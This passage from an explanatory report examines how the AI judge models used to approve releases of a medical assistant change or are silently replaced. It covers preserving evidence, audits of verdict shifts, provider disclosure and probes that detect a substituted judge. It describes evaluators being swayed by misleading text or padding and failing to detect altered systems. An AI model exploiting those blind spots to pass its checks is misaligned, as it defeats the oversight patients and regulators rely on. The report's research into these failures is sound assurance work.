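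If the company put its assistant on the market in August 2028 and used a judge released that month, it would have to keep the documents until August 2038. A judge with the median lifespan would be retired in December 2029. For more than eight years after that, the authorities could read about the judge but might be unable to test it.

Ku and Siddiqui distinguish three things a reviewer might want to know. Suppose a patient sues in 2031 over dangerous advice about ibuprofen, and the company's release test had included a nearly identical answer, which the evaluator passed.

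The reviewer could first ask what was decided. A signed record made at the time can show that the judge passed the answer and the company approved the release.

To check the basis for the judge's result, the reviewer would then need the judge's exact version, the prompt, the marking rules, the flag limit and the text that the judge read. The company can call the evidence independently verified only if someone outside its control has checked the record and signed the result. Ku and Siddiqui hold that a check by someone under the company's control supports a different kind of claim, which the company must label as such.

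Finally, the reviewer could ask what verdict the judge would have given under different conditions, for instance if the marking rules had required it to look for blood thinners. The record of the original verdict can't contain the answer. Someone has to run the judge with the changed rules while it is still available. If nobody did so and the judge is gone, the question can't be answered, however good the records are. Running the replacement would show only the replacement's verdict, and in one comparison in the paper, a host's recommended replacement reversed 38% of the old model's decisions.

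The test is demanding even while the judge is available. The reviewer should first measure how often the judge changes its verdict on identical input, then run the original and altered versions in pairs, under rules fixed beforehand. The alteration must produce a difference that is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. After thirty identical verdicts in a row, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 11%. Bringing that upper limit below 2.4% would take 157 identical verdicts, assuming the runs are independent.

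### What to preserve

Ku and Siddiqui propose that a company assemble a preservation package while the judge is still in use. The table applies the package's eleven items to judge A.

| Item | What the company would keep |
|---|---|
| Decision | The release, whether the company approved it, and the record behind the approval |
| Evaluator and settings | Provider, exact version, date, prompt, sampling settings, tools and any identifier the provider reports for its servers |
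| Rules and evidence | The marking rules, the 5% limit and the answers the judge read |
| Integrity and origin | Digests, signatures, and the names of whoever made the decision and assembled the package |
| Stability test | The plan, every repeated run and the measured rate of changed verdicts |
| What-if tests | A plan fixed in advance and the raw paired results, such as verdicts with and without a rule about blood thinners |
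| Availability | Whether anyone can still run judge A, under what arrangement and until when |
| Type of claim | Whether a later statement concerns the record, the basis, a what-if result or the judge's explanation |
| Verifier | Who checked the package, how, who controls them, and their signature |
| Type of explanation | Whether the model wrote the stated reason or fixed code produced it |
| Known gaps | Questions that nobody tested and that nobody can answer once judge A has gone |

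The entry on explanations is included because a model's stated reasons can change while its decision stays the same. In one of the two model families, this happened in 38 of 100 combinations of model and case, although the count includes trivial rewording. Ku and Siddiqui would therefore keep a judge's explanation as a record of what it wrote, not as evidence of why it reached the verdict.

Once the judge is gone, the what-if tests are the only item that can answer the third question, and they cover only the questions someone thought of in time. Nobody in 2028 can list everything a court might ask in 2031, but the last item at least requires the company to admit this before a dispute arises.

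The package is still a proposal. Ku and Siddiqui report that the file format accepts a valid example and rejects deliberately incomplete ones, but they don't report any use of it in a real dispute. They also warn that a file in the correct format can contain false claims. A reviewer has to confirm that the verifier's signature is genuine and that the company doesn't control the verifier.

### Putting the guarantees in fixed code

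Some engineers would keep the code around the model fixed and let the model change. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) built an assistant that writes investment briefings about 25 listed Korean companies. Ordinary code decides which sources and factual claims the model may use, and checks each answer for leaked internal data and for advice to buy or sell. If the model's answer is unusable, the code fills in a template instead.

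Ahn and Kim ran 30 questions three times on each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 270 runs in total. The checks that the code enforced, such as those for leaks and trading advice, passed every time. But the model's first attempt had the required form in only 234 runs, and 198 runs passed every check, including those on whether the answer had the right structure and cited the selected claims. The share of runs that passed every check was 86% with GPT-4.1 mini, 69% with Claude and 66% with Gemini.

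They also tested whether a good prompt could replace the code. With Claude alone and the rules only in its prompt, all 30 runs designed to provoke a violation produced one. With the code in place, no violations reached the reader, and the assistant gave a usable answer in all 120 runs of that experiment. A separate filter also stopped the violations, but it refused so often that usable answers fell to 88.

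This is good evidence that fixed code can maintain some guarantees when the model changes, but only those that code can check. Ahn and Kim did not test whether the factual claims were correct or whether the briefings were good. No one can repeat the Claude runs on Anthropic's own platforms, because Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested code that keeps permissions and rules fixed when the suppliers of an AI agent's tools and services change. They compared it with three other ways of handling faults across 2,400 simulated episodes, using scripted requests and made-up suppliers but no language model. When a supplier had carried out an action but its reply was lost or unusable, a system that always tried the next supplier performed the action twice in all 150 cases. Their code stopped and reported the uncertainty,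 so no second supplier repeated the action. But if the company retried with a supplier that didn't recognise repeated requests, that supplier still acted twice. A separately written system made from standard parts matched their code on every measure.

Their most useful result for assurance comes from 160 records of a change of supplier, which they generated and ran through their own validator. The validator requires unchanged rules and a match on every test case. It accepted four records, including one with no test cases, which trivially met the requirement to match every case. Requiring at least one case would close this loophole, though they concede that a single handpicked case could still be inadequate.

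In the hospital's chain, fixed code could apply the flag limit to every release, count unreadable replies as flags, and block a release if the judge isn't the one named on the certificate. Only the last check would have caught the change to judge B.

### What a frozen judge costs

The hospital can lose protection even if the company keeps the same judge, prompt and rule. As with Li's coding agents, the judge may miss more of the remaining mistakes as the assistant improves. Suppose judge A starts catching 60% of them instead of 90%, while its false alarm rate stays at 2%. The 5% rule then allows a true mistake rate of (5 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 5.2%, up from 3.4%. That leaves the hospital almost as exposed as it was under judge B.

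Repeated use makes this worse, because the company learns what its judge overlooks, or at least stops fixing it. In the release with 500 bad answers, judge A flagged 450. If the company corrected only those, 50 would remain. The assistant would be much safer, but if judge A marked the remaining answers the same way again, it would catch none of the 50, while its certificate still listed a 90% catch rate.

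Bicakci's system keeps the marking rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their writing to the judge. Secrecy can't work against a company that runs its own judge, so the audit firm has good reason to hold a separate set of questions. Even with secret rules, Bicakci notes, someone must update the rules for detecting hidden instructions by hand as new techniques appear. Each update changes the evaluator that the assurance was supposed to hold fixed.

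Preserving evidence also creates privacy risks. In its current form, the replay method in *ReplayAudit* requires showing the auditor the model checkpoints and batches of data, which may be confidential. An evidence package for a medical assistant could contain patients' questions, which the company would keep for years in case of a dispute.

These drawbacks are much greater for a judge that approves new releases than for one kept to answer questions about old ones. Judge A's blind spots matter less in a lawsuit, because the reviewer wants to know what that judge would have done, including its mistakes. The company could therefore move to a better judge for new releases, with fresh labels from clinicians, and keep judge A working for disputes. If judge A is proprietary, the company would need the provider's agreement to keep it running, and should ask for it before the retirement date.

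## How far verdicts move when the evaluator changes

Whether the company needs to keep judge A depends on how much a replacement would change the verdicts. If one competent judge could replace another with little effect on them, the hospital would need only a light certificate for each. Judges A and B differed enough to reverse a release decision, but they are invented, so they don't show how much real judges differ. Several recent experiments have measured how verdicts change when real judges are replaced.

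### Three version changes on the same proposals

Developers often assume that a newer judge will be stricter. Zhang and Yang tested this with three open-weight judges and the next version of each: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. They fixed the exact weights of all six, then had them score research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals for soundness and identified real defects.

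Of the 348 proposals, 48 formed an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with trusted labels for comparing an old evaluator with a new one. Twelve anchors were sound, 12 had known flaws, and 24 were an ordinary mix. Before each stage, the researchers locked their prompts, measures and analysis code so that they couldn't adjust them to suit the results. They made 14,882 calls to judges, including later tests on other models and on code.

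| Replacement | Average change on the anchors (in standard deviations) | Average change on the other proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, but possibly no change | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

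Two of the three new judges were clearly more lenient than the old ones, so a new judge can't be assumed to score like the one it replaces. For anyone using a judge to draw up a shortlist, which proposals reach the top 30% matters more than the average score. If a funder picked 66 of 220 proposals with Qwen 3.5, switching to Qwen 3.6 would replace about 24 of them.

Some of that turnover would occur without a new version, because judges at ordinary settings don't score a proposal identically every time. To measure this, Zhang and Yang had each judge score the proposals again. Between two runs of the same Qwen judge, 24% of the top 30% changed for version 3.5 and 29% for version 3.6. After allowing for this, they attribute about 12 percentage points of the turnover to the new version of Qwen, 35 to the new version of Gemma and 14 to the new version of Mistral.

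Adding those points to the noise gives a total turnover of about 38% for Qwen, 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral. Only the Qwen figure matches the table. The Mistral figure is especially unreliable because 86% of pairs are tied, so the tie-breaking rule largely decides which proposals make the shortlist. In all three families, the new versions changed the shortlist more than chance would, but the 59% figure deserves little weight.

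### A judge that stopped telling proposals apart

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The parser could read every reply, and the judge's written reasons were specific to each proposal, so neither parsing errors nor generic replies explain the result. When asked only to list defects, Mistral 3.2 listed more in the flawed anchors (8.75 on average) than in the sound ones (8.0), whereas its predecessor had listed more in the sound ones. The new version could find differences between proposals but no longer gave them different scores as a result.

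Changing the temperature setting did not help. Rewording the marking prompt without changing its meaning partly helped, raising the spread of scores on the anchors from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version under the original wording.

The collapse also depended on the task. Zhang and Yang gave the judges 48 pieces of code, half of them with a planted bug. Mistral 3.2 was far more lenient than 3.1 but separated good code from bad almost as well, and its most common score accounted for only 31% of cases. A company could correctly certify Mistral 3.2 for code review and then find it useless for marking proposals.

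### Giving both versions the same information

A new version might score differently because it has more information, perhaps because its training data included some of these papers. If that explains the difference, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together.

Zhang and Yang had a model from another family extract five or six neutral facts from each proposal, such as its method and datasets, and gave them to the Qwen and Gemma judges. In another condition, the judges also received a short list of defects drawn from the reviewers' findings. The placebo for the facts was a set of statements about the research area that revealed nothing about the proposal, and the placebo for the defects was a list written for a different proposal.

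The real facts narrowed the gap between old and new versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. The irrelevant facts narrowed it by more, 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma. So any small effect the facts had came from adding text, relevant or not. The defect lists seemed to help with Qwen, but the researchers found no effect when they repeated the test on Mistral with their prediction fixed in advance.

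Differences in knowledge therefore seem to explain little of the gap. The test was limited, though, because the facts touched on only about 5% of the problems reviewers had found, and the defect lists on 29%. Evidence written by experts might do better, but the experiment did not include any.

In a secondary result from the placebos, attaching another proposal's defect list to a sound proposal lowered its score by 0.95 points under Qwen 3.5 but by only 0.30 under Qwen 3.6. A company that changes its judge may also change how easily misleading text sways the verdicts.

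### Three kinds of change, three remedies

Zhang and Yang model a judge as a formula that weighs several criteria and converts the total into a score:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's mark on each criterion, w is that criterion's weight, b is a fixed bonus or penalty, and g is the rule that converts the total into a score. A replacement can change b, w or g. The table gives invented scores for five of the assistant's answers, with a pass mark of 6.

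| Answer | Old judge | New judge, moved scale (b) | New judge, changed order (w) | New judge, lost discrimination (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Answers that pass | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | B, C, D | All |

If the new evaluator scores every answer one point higher, D also passes. The company can correct for this by raising the pass mark to 7, so that only A, B and C pass, as before.

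A change in the order of the answers is harder to notice because the average is still 6.2 and three answers still pass, although D has replaced A among them. It is also harder to repair because any pass mark low enough to admit A would also admit D.

Converting the old scores into new ones won't work. Suppose the old judge weighted accuracy at 0.7 and caution at 0.3. An answer with 8 for accuracy and 3 for caution scored 6.5, and so did one with 5 for accuracy and 10 for caution. A new judge with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 scores them 5.0 and 8.0, and no formula can convert 6.5 into both. To compare releases, the company has to rescore the earlier ones with the new judge or keep the old judge.

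If a judge gives every answer the same score, any pass mark will admit all of the answers or none. The company should not use that judge, because recalibrating its scores cannot make them separate good answers from bad.

Real replacements are less clear-cut. The Qwen replacement comes closest to a simple shift in scale, the Mistral replacement distinguished less well between proposals, and the Gemma replacement changed the order of the proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the highest-rated third. These shifts largely cancelled out, so the average moved by only 0.11.

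That change in order was probably an improvement. Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A company that switched to Gemma 4 would have a better judge but could no longer compare its old scores with the new ones.

Recalibration can also go wrong. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line on 24 anchors to convert old scores into new ones, then tested it on other proposals. For Qwen, the average gap went from 0.18 standard deviations in one direction to 0.20 in the other. For Gemma 3, it grew from 0.06 to 0.74, because the model had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope. The fitted line would have converted an old score of 5 into 0.8.

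A random sample of proposals worked better for Qwen, where a line fitted on 40 or more typically removed about three quarters of the average gap. The correction did little beyond reducing the average gap. Even a line fitted on all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved, for both Qwen and Gemma.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Each kind of change needs a different remedy, so a company has to know which one it faces before the new judge scores anything important. Zhang and Yang propose a short audit of about 200 calls, in which the judges score an anchor set of both sound and flawed cases. The company then asks three questions in order.

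| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell cases apart? | More than half its scores are identical, or its average scores for sound and flawed cases are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Do not use it |
| Has the order changed? | The old and new judges agree on the order less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
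| Has only the scale moved? | More than 10% of cases land on the other side of the pass mark | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The researchers chose these thresholds by convention and wrote them up as a formal rule after seeing much of their data, so the rule's fit to the three original replacements is weak evidence for it. They then fixed the thresholds and tested them on two new pairs of judges from commercial providers.

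GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. It still separated sound anchors from flawed ones, but it changed 6 of 48 decisions (12.5%) at the pass mark, so the rule required recalibration. When both models scored 220 more proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter and changed 33% of the decisions, so the anchors had badly understated the problem. Recalibrating on the anchors reduced the share of changed decisions to 19%.

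DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash and changed 8 of the 48 decisions. The rule again required recalibration, but the researchers did not check this pair on a larger set.

The rule fixed in advance had thresholds only for a collapsed judge and for changed decisions, so it didn't test the middle question, whether the order had changed. On a measure where 1 means an identical order, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with each other on the anchors, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for each model with itself. Under the full procedure, the company should have rescored everything. Qwen also fails the order question, although Zhang and Yang treat its change as mostly a moved scale. The differences are small enough that 48 anchors may not settle whether the order changed. The audit is much better at catching a collapsed judge than at telling a moved scale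 from a changed order.

Catching a collapse is still worth 200 calls. With the check for identical scores included, 32 anchors identified Mistral's collapse every time, and 12 identified it 84% of the time. About 24 were enough for judges that still worked. The researchers advise a larger check for results near a threshold.

The anchors need a deliberate mix of good and bad cases. If 5% of the assistant's answers are bad, a random sample of 24 has a 29% chance of including no bad ones, so the company would have to add answers that clinicians have already marked as bad. It should also use answers about medicines, since Mistral 3.2 would have passed an audit on code.

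### Larger, newer and different judges

Yang and colleagues compared upgrading a judge to a larger model, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters up to 32 billion, with upgrading it through four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They checked the judges against human labels on several sets of cases and ran 18 tests, each of a step from one judge to the next.

Only two of the 18 steps were reliable improvements, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No new MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points on any set of paired answers. On the PandaLM set, the largest Qwen3 model was 76.9% accurate and the smallest was 77.9% accurate.

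Similar accuracy across MiniMax releases doesn't show that they are interchangeable, because equally accurate judges can reach different verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7 was right on 85.7% of PandaLM cases. Another judge with the same accuracy could be wrong on a different 14.3%, so the two would disagree on 28.6% of cases. The statistical test that Yang and colleagues used checks whether the cases a new judge newly gets right outnumber those it newly gets wrong, so it would not distinguish a judge that corrected 50 errors and made 50 new ones from one that changed nothing.

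Better judges were less biased, though none was free of bias. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the smallest Qwen3's verdict in 32% of LLMBar cases and the MiniMax releases' verdicts in 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest release, M2.7, was at the top of that range. Harmless padding misled the smallest Qwen3 in 55% of cases and the MiniMax judges in about 13%.

When its judge model is retired, a company may have to switch to one from another family. Zhang and Yang compared all 12 cross-family pairs among their six open-weight judges, using scores they had already collected. Switching judges changed between 40% and 77% of the top 30%, and up to 59% of accept-or-reject decisions. The switch they consider most realistic, from Qwen 3.6 to Gemma 4, changed 40% of the top 30%.

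A provider's recommended replacement may not give verdicts similar to the old model's. Groq, which hosts open-weight models, recommends GPT-OSS 120B to customers who used Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-OSS 20B to those who used Llama 3.1 8B. All four models had already made approve-or-decline decisions on the same 50 cases, so Ku and Siddiqui could compare each old model with its recommended replacement.

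| Recommended replacement | Decisions reversed | Old approval rate | New approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-OSS 120B | 19 of 50 (38%) | 46% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-OSS 20B | 32 of 50 (64%) | 98% | 34% |

The 64% is less informative than the 38% because Llama 3.1 8B had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so any model that rejected a fair number of them would reverse many of Llama's decisions. Ku and Siddiqui put more weight on the 38%, although with only 50 cases the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 52%.

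The settings also differed, which weakens both comparisons. The Llama models could write at most 120 tokens (words or parts of words) and had no reasoning setting, while the GPT-OSS models could write 900 and had their reasoning effort set to low. Some of the reversals may come from the extra room to reason. But differences this large can also occur with identical settings, under which GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B disagreed on 15 of the 50 cases (30%). Repeated runs of the same model gave varying decisions in only about 2% of cases.

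GPT-OSS 120B reversed 19 decisions, 18 of them from approve to decline. That looks more like a stricter standard than a different ranking of the cases, and a stricter standard should be easier to correct. But the models answered only yes or no, so a company that kept only those answers would have no pass mark to adjust. It would do better to ask its judge for a score and apply the pass mark itself.

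These studies found no consistent shift toward leniency or strictness that a company could plan for. Qwen 3.6, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were more lenient than the judges they replaced, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B were stricter. All the studies also found that an average can hide most of what changed.

### Retraining a judge on newer answers

Verdicts can move less when a company trains its own judge and updates only the training data. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Singh, Xu and colleagues trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair in which exactly one was right. They used all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods.

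For each combination, the researchers trained one judge on answers from weaker, mostly older models and another on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones. On the competition maths problems in the main experiment, the weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the stronger ones 42% to 50%.

On the weaker models' answers, the newer judges were about as accurate as the older ones, ranging from 3.3 points less accurate to 2.1 points more accurate depending on the combination. On the stronger models' answers, the newer judges were more accurate in every combination, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

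Results for judges that were not retrained suggest a drawback to keeping an evaluator fixed. All nine older judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models'. This matches what Li found with coding agents.

Older judges can also be updated, which takes fewer resources than training new ones from scratch. Using one of the training methods, Singh and colleagues continued training the three older judges on the stronger models' answers. Two of them then came within a point, on those answers, of a judge trained on such answers from the start.

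These replacements are about as mild as they get, because the old and new judges share a base model and a task. New questions were a bigger problem than new judges. Nearly all the judges did worse on maths problems that had not appeared in their training, in one case by 10.2 points. This suggests that a specially trained judge at the hospital would need checking when patients start asking about a new medicine, even if the company had not changed the judge.

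### Tasks with and without a reference answer

Verdicts move less when a judge only has to check an answer against a reference. In *DepthCharge*, Sheppert (2026) tested five models on increasingly specialised factual questions about medicine, law, history and quantum computing. The system looked up the relevant fact before asking each question, and an evaluator model then decided whether the answer contained it, which is a narrower task than judging whether the answer was good.

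Three evaluators from different model families marked the same 100 answers and passed 68%, 70% and 66% of them. All three produced the same ranking of the five models. This is the strongest evidence in these studies for treating evaluators as interchangeable.

Individual verdicts varied more between evaluators than the totals did. Each pair of evaluators agreed on 82% to 90% of the answers, and all three agreed on 77%. The totals stayed close because the disagreements mostly cancelled out. The two evaluators who agreed most often disagreed on ten answers, six in one direction and four in the other, so their pass rates differed by only two points. A company that used these verdicts to decide which answers to rewrite would get a different list from each evaluator.

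Whether a shift counts as small also depends on the rule being applied. A four-point spread doesn't change the ranking of models that are far apart. Under the company's 5% rule it could change the verdict, since judges A and B differed by less than two points and reached opposite results. An auditor should compare the likely shift with the distance between the current result and the limit.

The company could make its judge easier to replace by giving it reference answers where they exist. For questions about a medicine's maximum dose, the judge could check whether the answer contains the figure from the official product information. For other questions, such as whether the assistant should have asked about a blood thinner, the judge would still have to weigh what the answer left out.

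A task with definite right answers does not by itself keep scores stable. In the code-review test, where the bugs were real but the judges had no answer key, Qwen's average score moved by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 on the proposals. But Mistral's moved by 0.79, more than it did on the proposals.

Verdicts are least stable where experts disagree among themselves. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals for AI safety research. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. After it, the figure was 68% for judgements in which the researchers felt strongly confident. Keeping only comparisons with a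 clear gap in scores left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the 92 pairs, or about 55. A model that guessed would do at least that well about one time in 25. Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had been able to confer and the models had not. A member of the team conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models did worse than two researchers who had discussed the proposals.

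The lowest-scoring frontier model that Baig and colleagues tested got about 41%, no better than chance. With 92 pairs, luck alone can move a score by ten points either way, so a laboratory choosing a replacement judge couldn't rely on a gap of a few points between two candidates.

The weak agreement among researchers also limits what an audit could do here. If experts gave anchor labels before talking to each other, the labels would be close to random, and a company could not use them to tell a better replacement judge from a worse one.

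## Whether anyone can tell that an evaluator was replaced

Reassessment after a change works only if someone knows about the change. When a provider replaces the model behind a judge, the provider knows at once. The company finds out if it reads the provider's changelog or tests the judge. The hospital relies most on the certificate but is the last to learn that the certificate no longer describes the judge in use.

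### One audit, repeated over 13 months

Facchini repeated a fairness audit to see how long its findings stayed true. Each language model acted as a venture-capital fund. It read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to offer. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Names signalled gender and one of six origins. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. This gave 216 founders, and each model assessed each one 25 times. The rounds in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 took 248,400 model calls in total.

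Facchini started with four models. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route and under the same name.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What became of it | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | No minimum | About 3.5 months |
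| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI, which hosted it, withdrew it from its standard service on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is on record |

Together AI promises just three days' notice when it redirects requests from one model to another.

GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from elite universities, but the average gap fell from €16,950 to €12,966. In 2025 it had also favoured founders with French names over those with White American names by 0.30 standard deviations, but by 2026 that advantage had disappeared. The penalties for having studied in China or Britain rather than the United States shrank by 60% and 79%. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini tracked had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). When he repeated the audit five weeks later, he detected no change in any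 of them.

The evidence has two weak points. Only 36 names signalled gender and origin, and once Facchini allowed for differences between names, the overall pattern had clearly changed but no single effect had. His software also did not record which model OpenAI served in 2025, so he could identify it only from the code that made the requests. He kept the prompts, which were identical to the last character in both years, so a change of wording can't be the explanation.

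Replacing a retired model changed the bias more. DeepSeek's old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the ones it funded about €30,400 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported that the gap had shrunk by two thirds, and missed that most of the bias had shifted to the decision whether to invest.

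### A property of the class, evidence about one model

The bias itself persisted through all these changes. All 16 runs, across five providers, favoured elite universities. In a further test of six models on six pitches, the preference appeared in 33 of 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the bias is a property of the whole class of models, probably because developers train them on similar data. Each measurement of its size, however, applies only to one model on one date. The general finding that language models favour founders from elite universities was true in both years, but the finding that GPT-4.1 favours them by €16,950 no longer held in the second.

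He draws two possible remedies from this. An auditor can test many models, including successive versions, and certify only what holds for all of them. Alternatively, the organisation responsible for the system can get control over when the model changes, through fixed versions, binding notice and a record of which model answered each request.

The first remedy would help the hospital less than it would help a regulator of hiring tools. Some findings seem to hold for judges in general, such as Li's finding that they accept more failed fixes from more capable coding agents. An auditor could warn of that whichever judge the company used. But the company's flag limit depends on its own judge's error rates, so the hospital can learn what to worry about from a general finding, but the finding can't be used to set the limit.

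### What providers disclose

Providers publish a lot about safety, but outsiders can't link that information to the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The scores are based only on public documents, terms of service and ordinary use of the companies' interfaces.

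| Practice | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a new safety evaluation for major releases | 6 |
| Publishes which dated version each general name points to | 2 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested in its safety report | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Lets an outsider match the model that answers a request to a published evaluation | 0 |

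A model's name does not always identify the exact version used. OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but customers request a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025, and the report does not state which dated version produced the results. Over 19 months, DeepSeek released ten successive models under the single name "deepseek-chat".

Six of nine providers re-evaluate their major releases, but each provider decides what counts as major, and a new safety filter or a rewritten system prompt may not qualify. Abraham and Bucknall call such undisclosed changes silent updates. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using, so a regulator who tried it would learn little about the model that the company's judge runs on.

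One author did the scoring and the other checked the evidence behind each score, so another team might count differently. A zero means only that they found no public evidence of a practice. Providers may keep excellent internal records, but the hospital can't rely on records that nobody outside the provider has seen.

Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, shows that better disclosure is feasible. It identifies each version of a model by a digest of its contents and keeps old versions available. A customer who noted the digest during an audit could later check whether the same version was still in use. Together AI was the only one of seven hosts to publish the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts often save money by rounding a model's weights to a lower precision, so the same model can behave differently on two hosts.

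### Why quality scores miss a substitute

Without such records, a company's ordinary quality checks might not expose a change of judge. The company checks the assistant using the judge's verdicts, and the figure it sees most often about the judge is the share of answers flagged. That share fell when judge B arrived, and staff would most likely have read the drop as an improvement in the assistant.

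Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested how well quality scores reveal that a system has been altered. They changed one part of a language-model system at a time, such as the model or its instructions, and had several evaluators score the answers, 7,560 in all. When they substituted another model, a judge built on GPT-5-nano accepted 98.6% of its answers, compared with 99.7% of the original system's. A company monitoring this score would have seen a drop of about one percentage point.

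Across six kinds of alteration, fixed rules accepted 88.6% of the altered systems' answers, a small open-weight judge accepted 89.3%, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. The paper's explanation is that most altered systems still gave acceptable answers, which a better judge is better at recognising. Greater leniency explains part of the rise, since GPT-5-nano also accepted more of the unaltered system's answers than the rules did. But the gap in acceptance rates between the unaltered and altered systems also narrowed, from 9.0 points under the rules to 5.6 under GPT-5-nano.

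GPT-5-nano was also asked directly to flag answers that seemed to come from a system departing from its declared policy. It flagged 54% of the answers from the unaltered system and 51% to 53% of those from two of the altered ones, which is no better than guessing.

Scores do reveal a large drop in ability. When the substitute had less than a quarter as many parameters as the declared model, the rules accepted 86% of its answers, and a stricter version accepted only 38%. In another pair, the substitute scored higher than the declared model (100% against 92.8%). A company watching for falling scores would catch a provider that served a much worse model, but not one that served a similar or better model with different blind spots.

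Su and colleagues prove that if the original and altered systems' outputs on the test cases have the same distribution, an evaluator that examines only outputs can do no better than chance at telling the systems apart, however many outputs it examines. To detect a substitute, the company has to ask questions that the substitute would answer differently.

### The arithmetic of fixed probes

A probe is a fixed question that the company sends repeatedly because it expects different models to answer it differently. Suppose that on 5% of probes, a substitute gives an answer that the genuine judge would never give. The chance that 60 probes in a row fail to reveal the substitute is then 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

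A provider may also divert only some calls, perhaps when its machines are busy. If a tenth of calls go to the substitute, a probe gets a telltale answer only 0.5% of the time, and the company needs about 600 probes for the same certainty. In general, with a 5% chance of missing the substitute:

probes needed = 3.0 / (share of calls diverted × share of probes answered differently)

The 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 20, or of one divided by the 5% chance of a miss.

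This calculation assumes that the genuine judge never gives a telltale answer. If it gave one on 1% of probes, a test of 60 probes would produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time. To keep that risk below 5%, the judge's rate of telltale answers must be under one in 1,200. The company can be 95% confident of this only after collecting about 3,600 answers from the genuine judge and finding no telltale ones. The number of reference answers needed grows in proportion to the number of probes.

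The next table compares these costs with how much each diversion would weaken the hospital's protection if the provider sent calls to judge B at random.

| Share of calls sent to judge B | Probes needed | Reference answers needed | Highest true share of bad answers that passes the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 3.4% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 360,000 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 600 | 36,000 | 3.6% |
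| 30% | 200 | 12,000 | 4.0% |
| All | 60 | 3,600 | 5.8% |

The diversions that are hardest to detect also do the least harm to the 5% rule, so the company does not need to pursue a 1% diversion. This assumes that the provider diverts calls at random. If it sent only the longest conversations to a cheaper model, the same 10% of calls could include many of the hardest cases.

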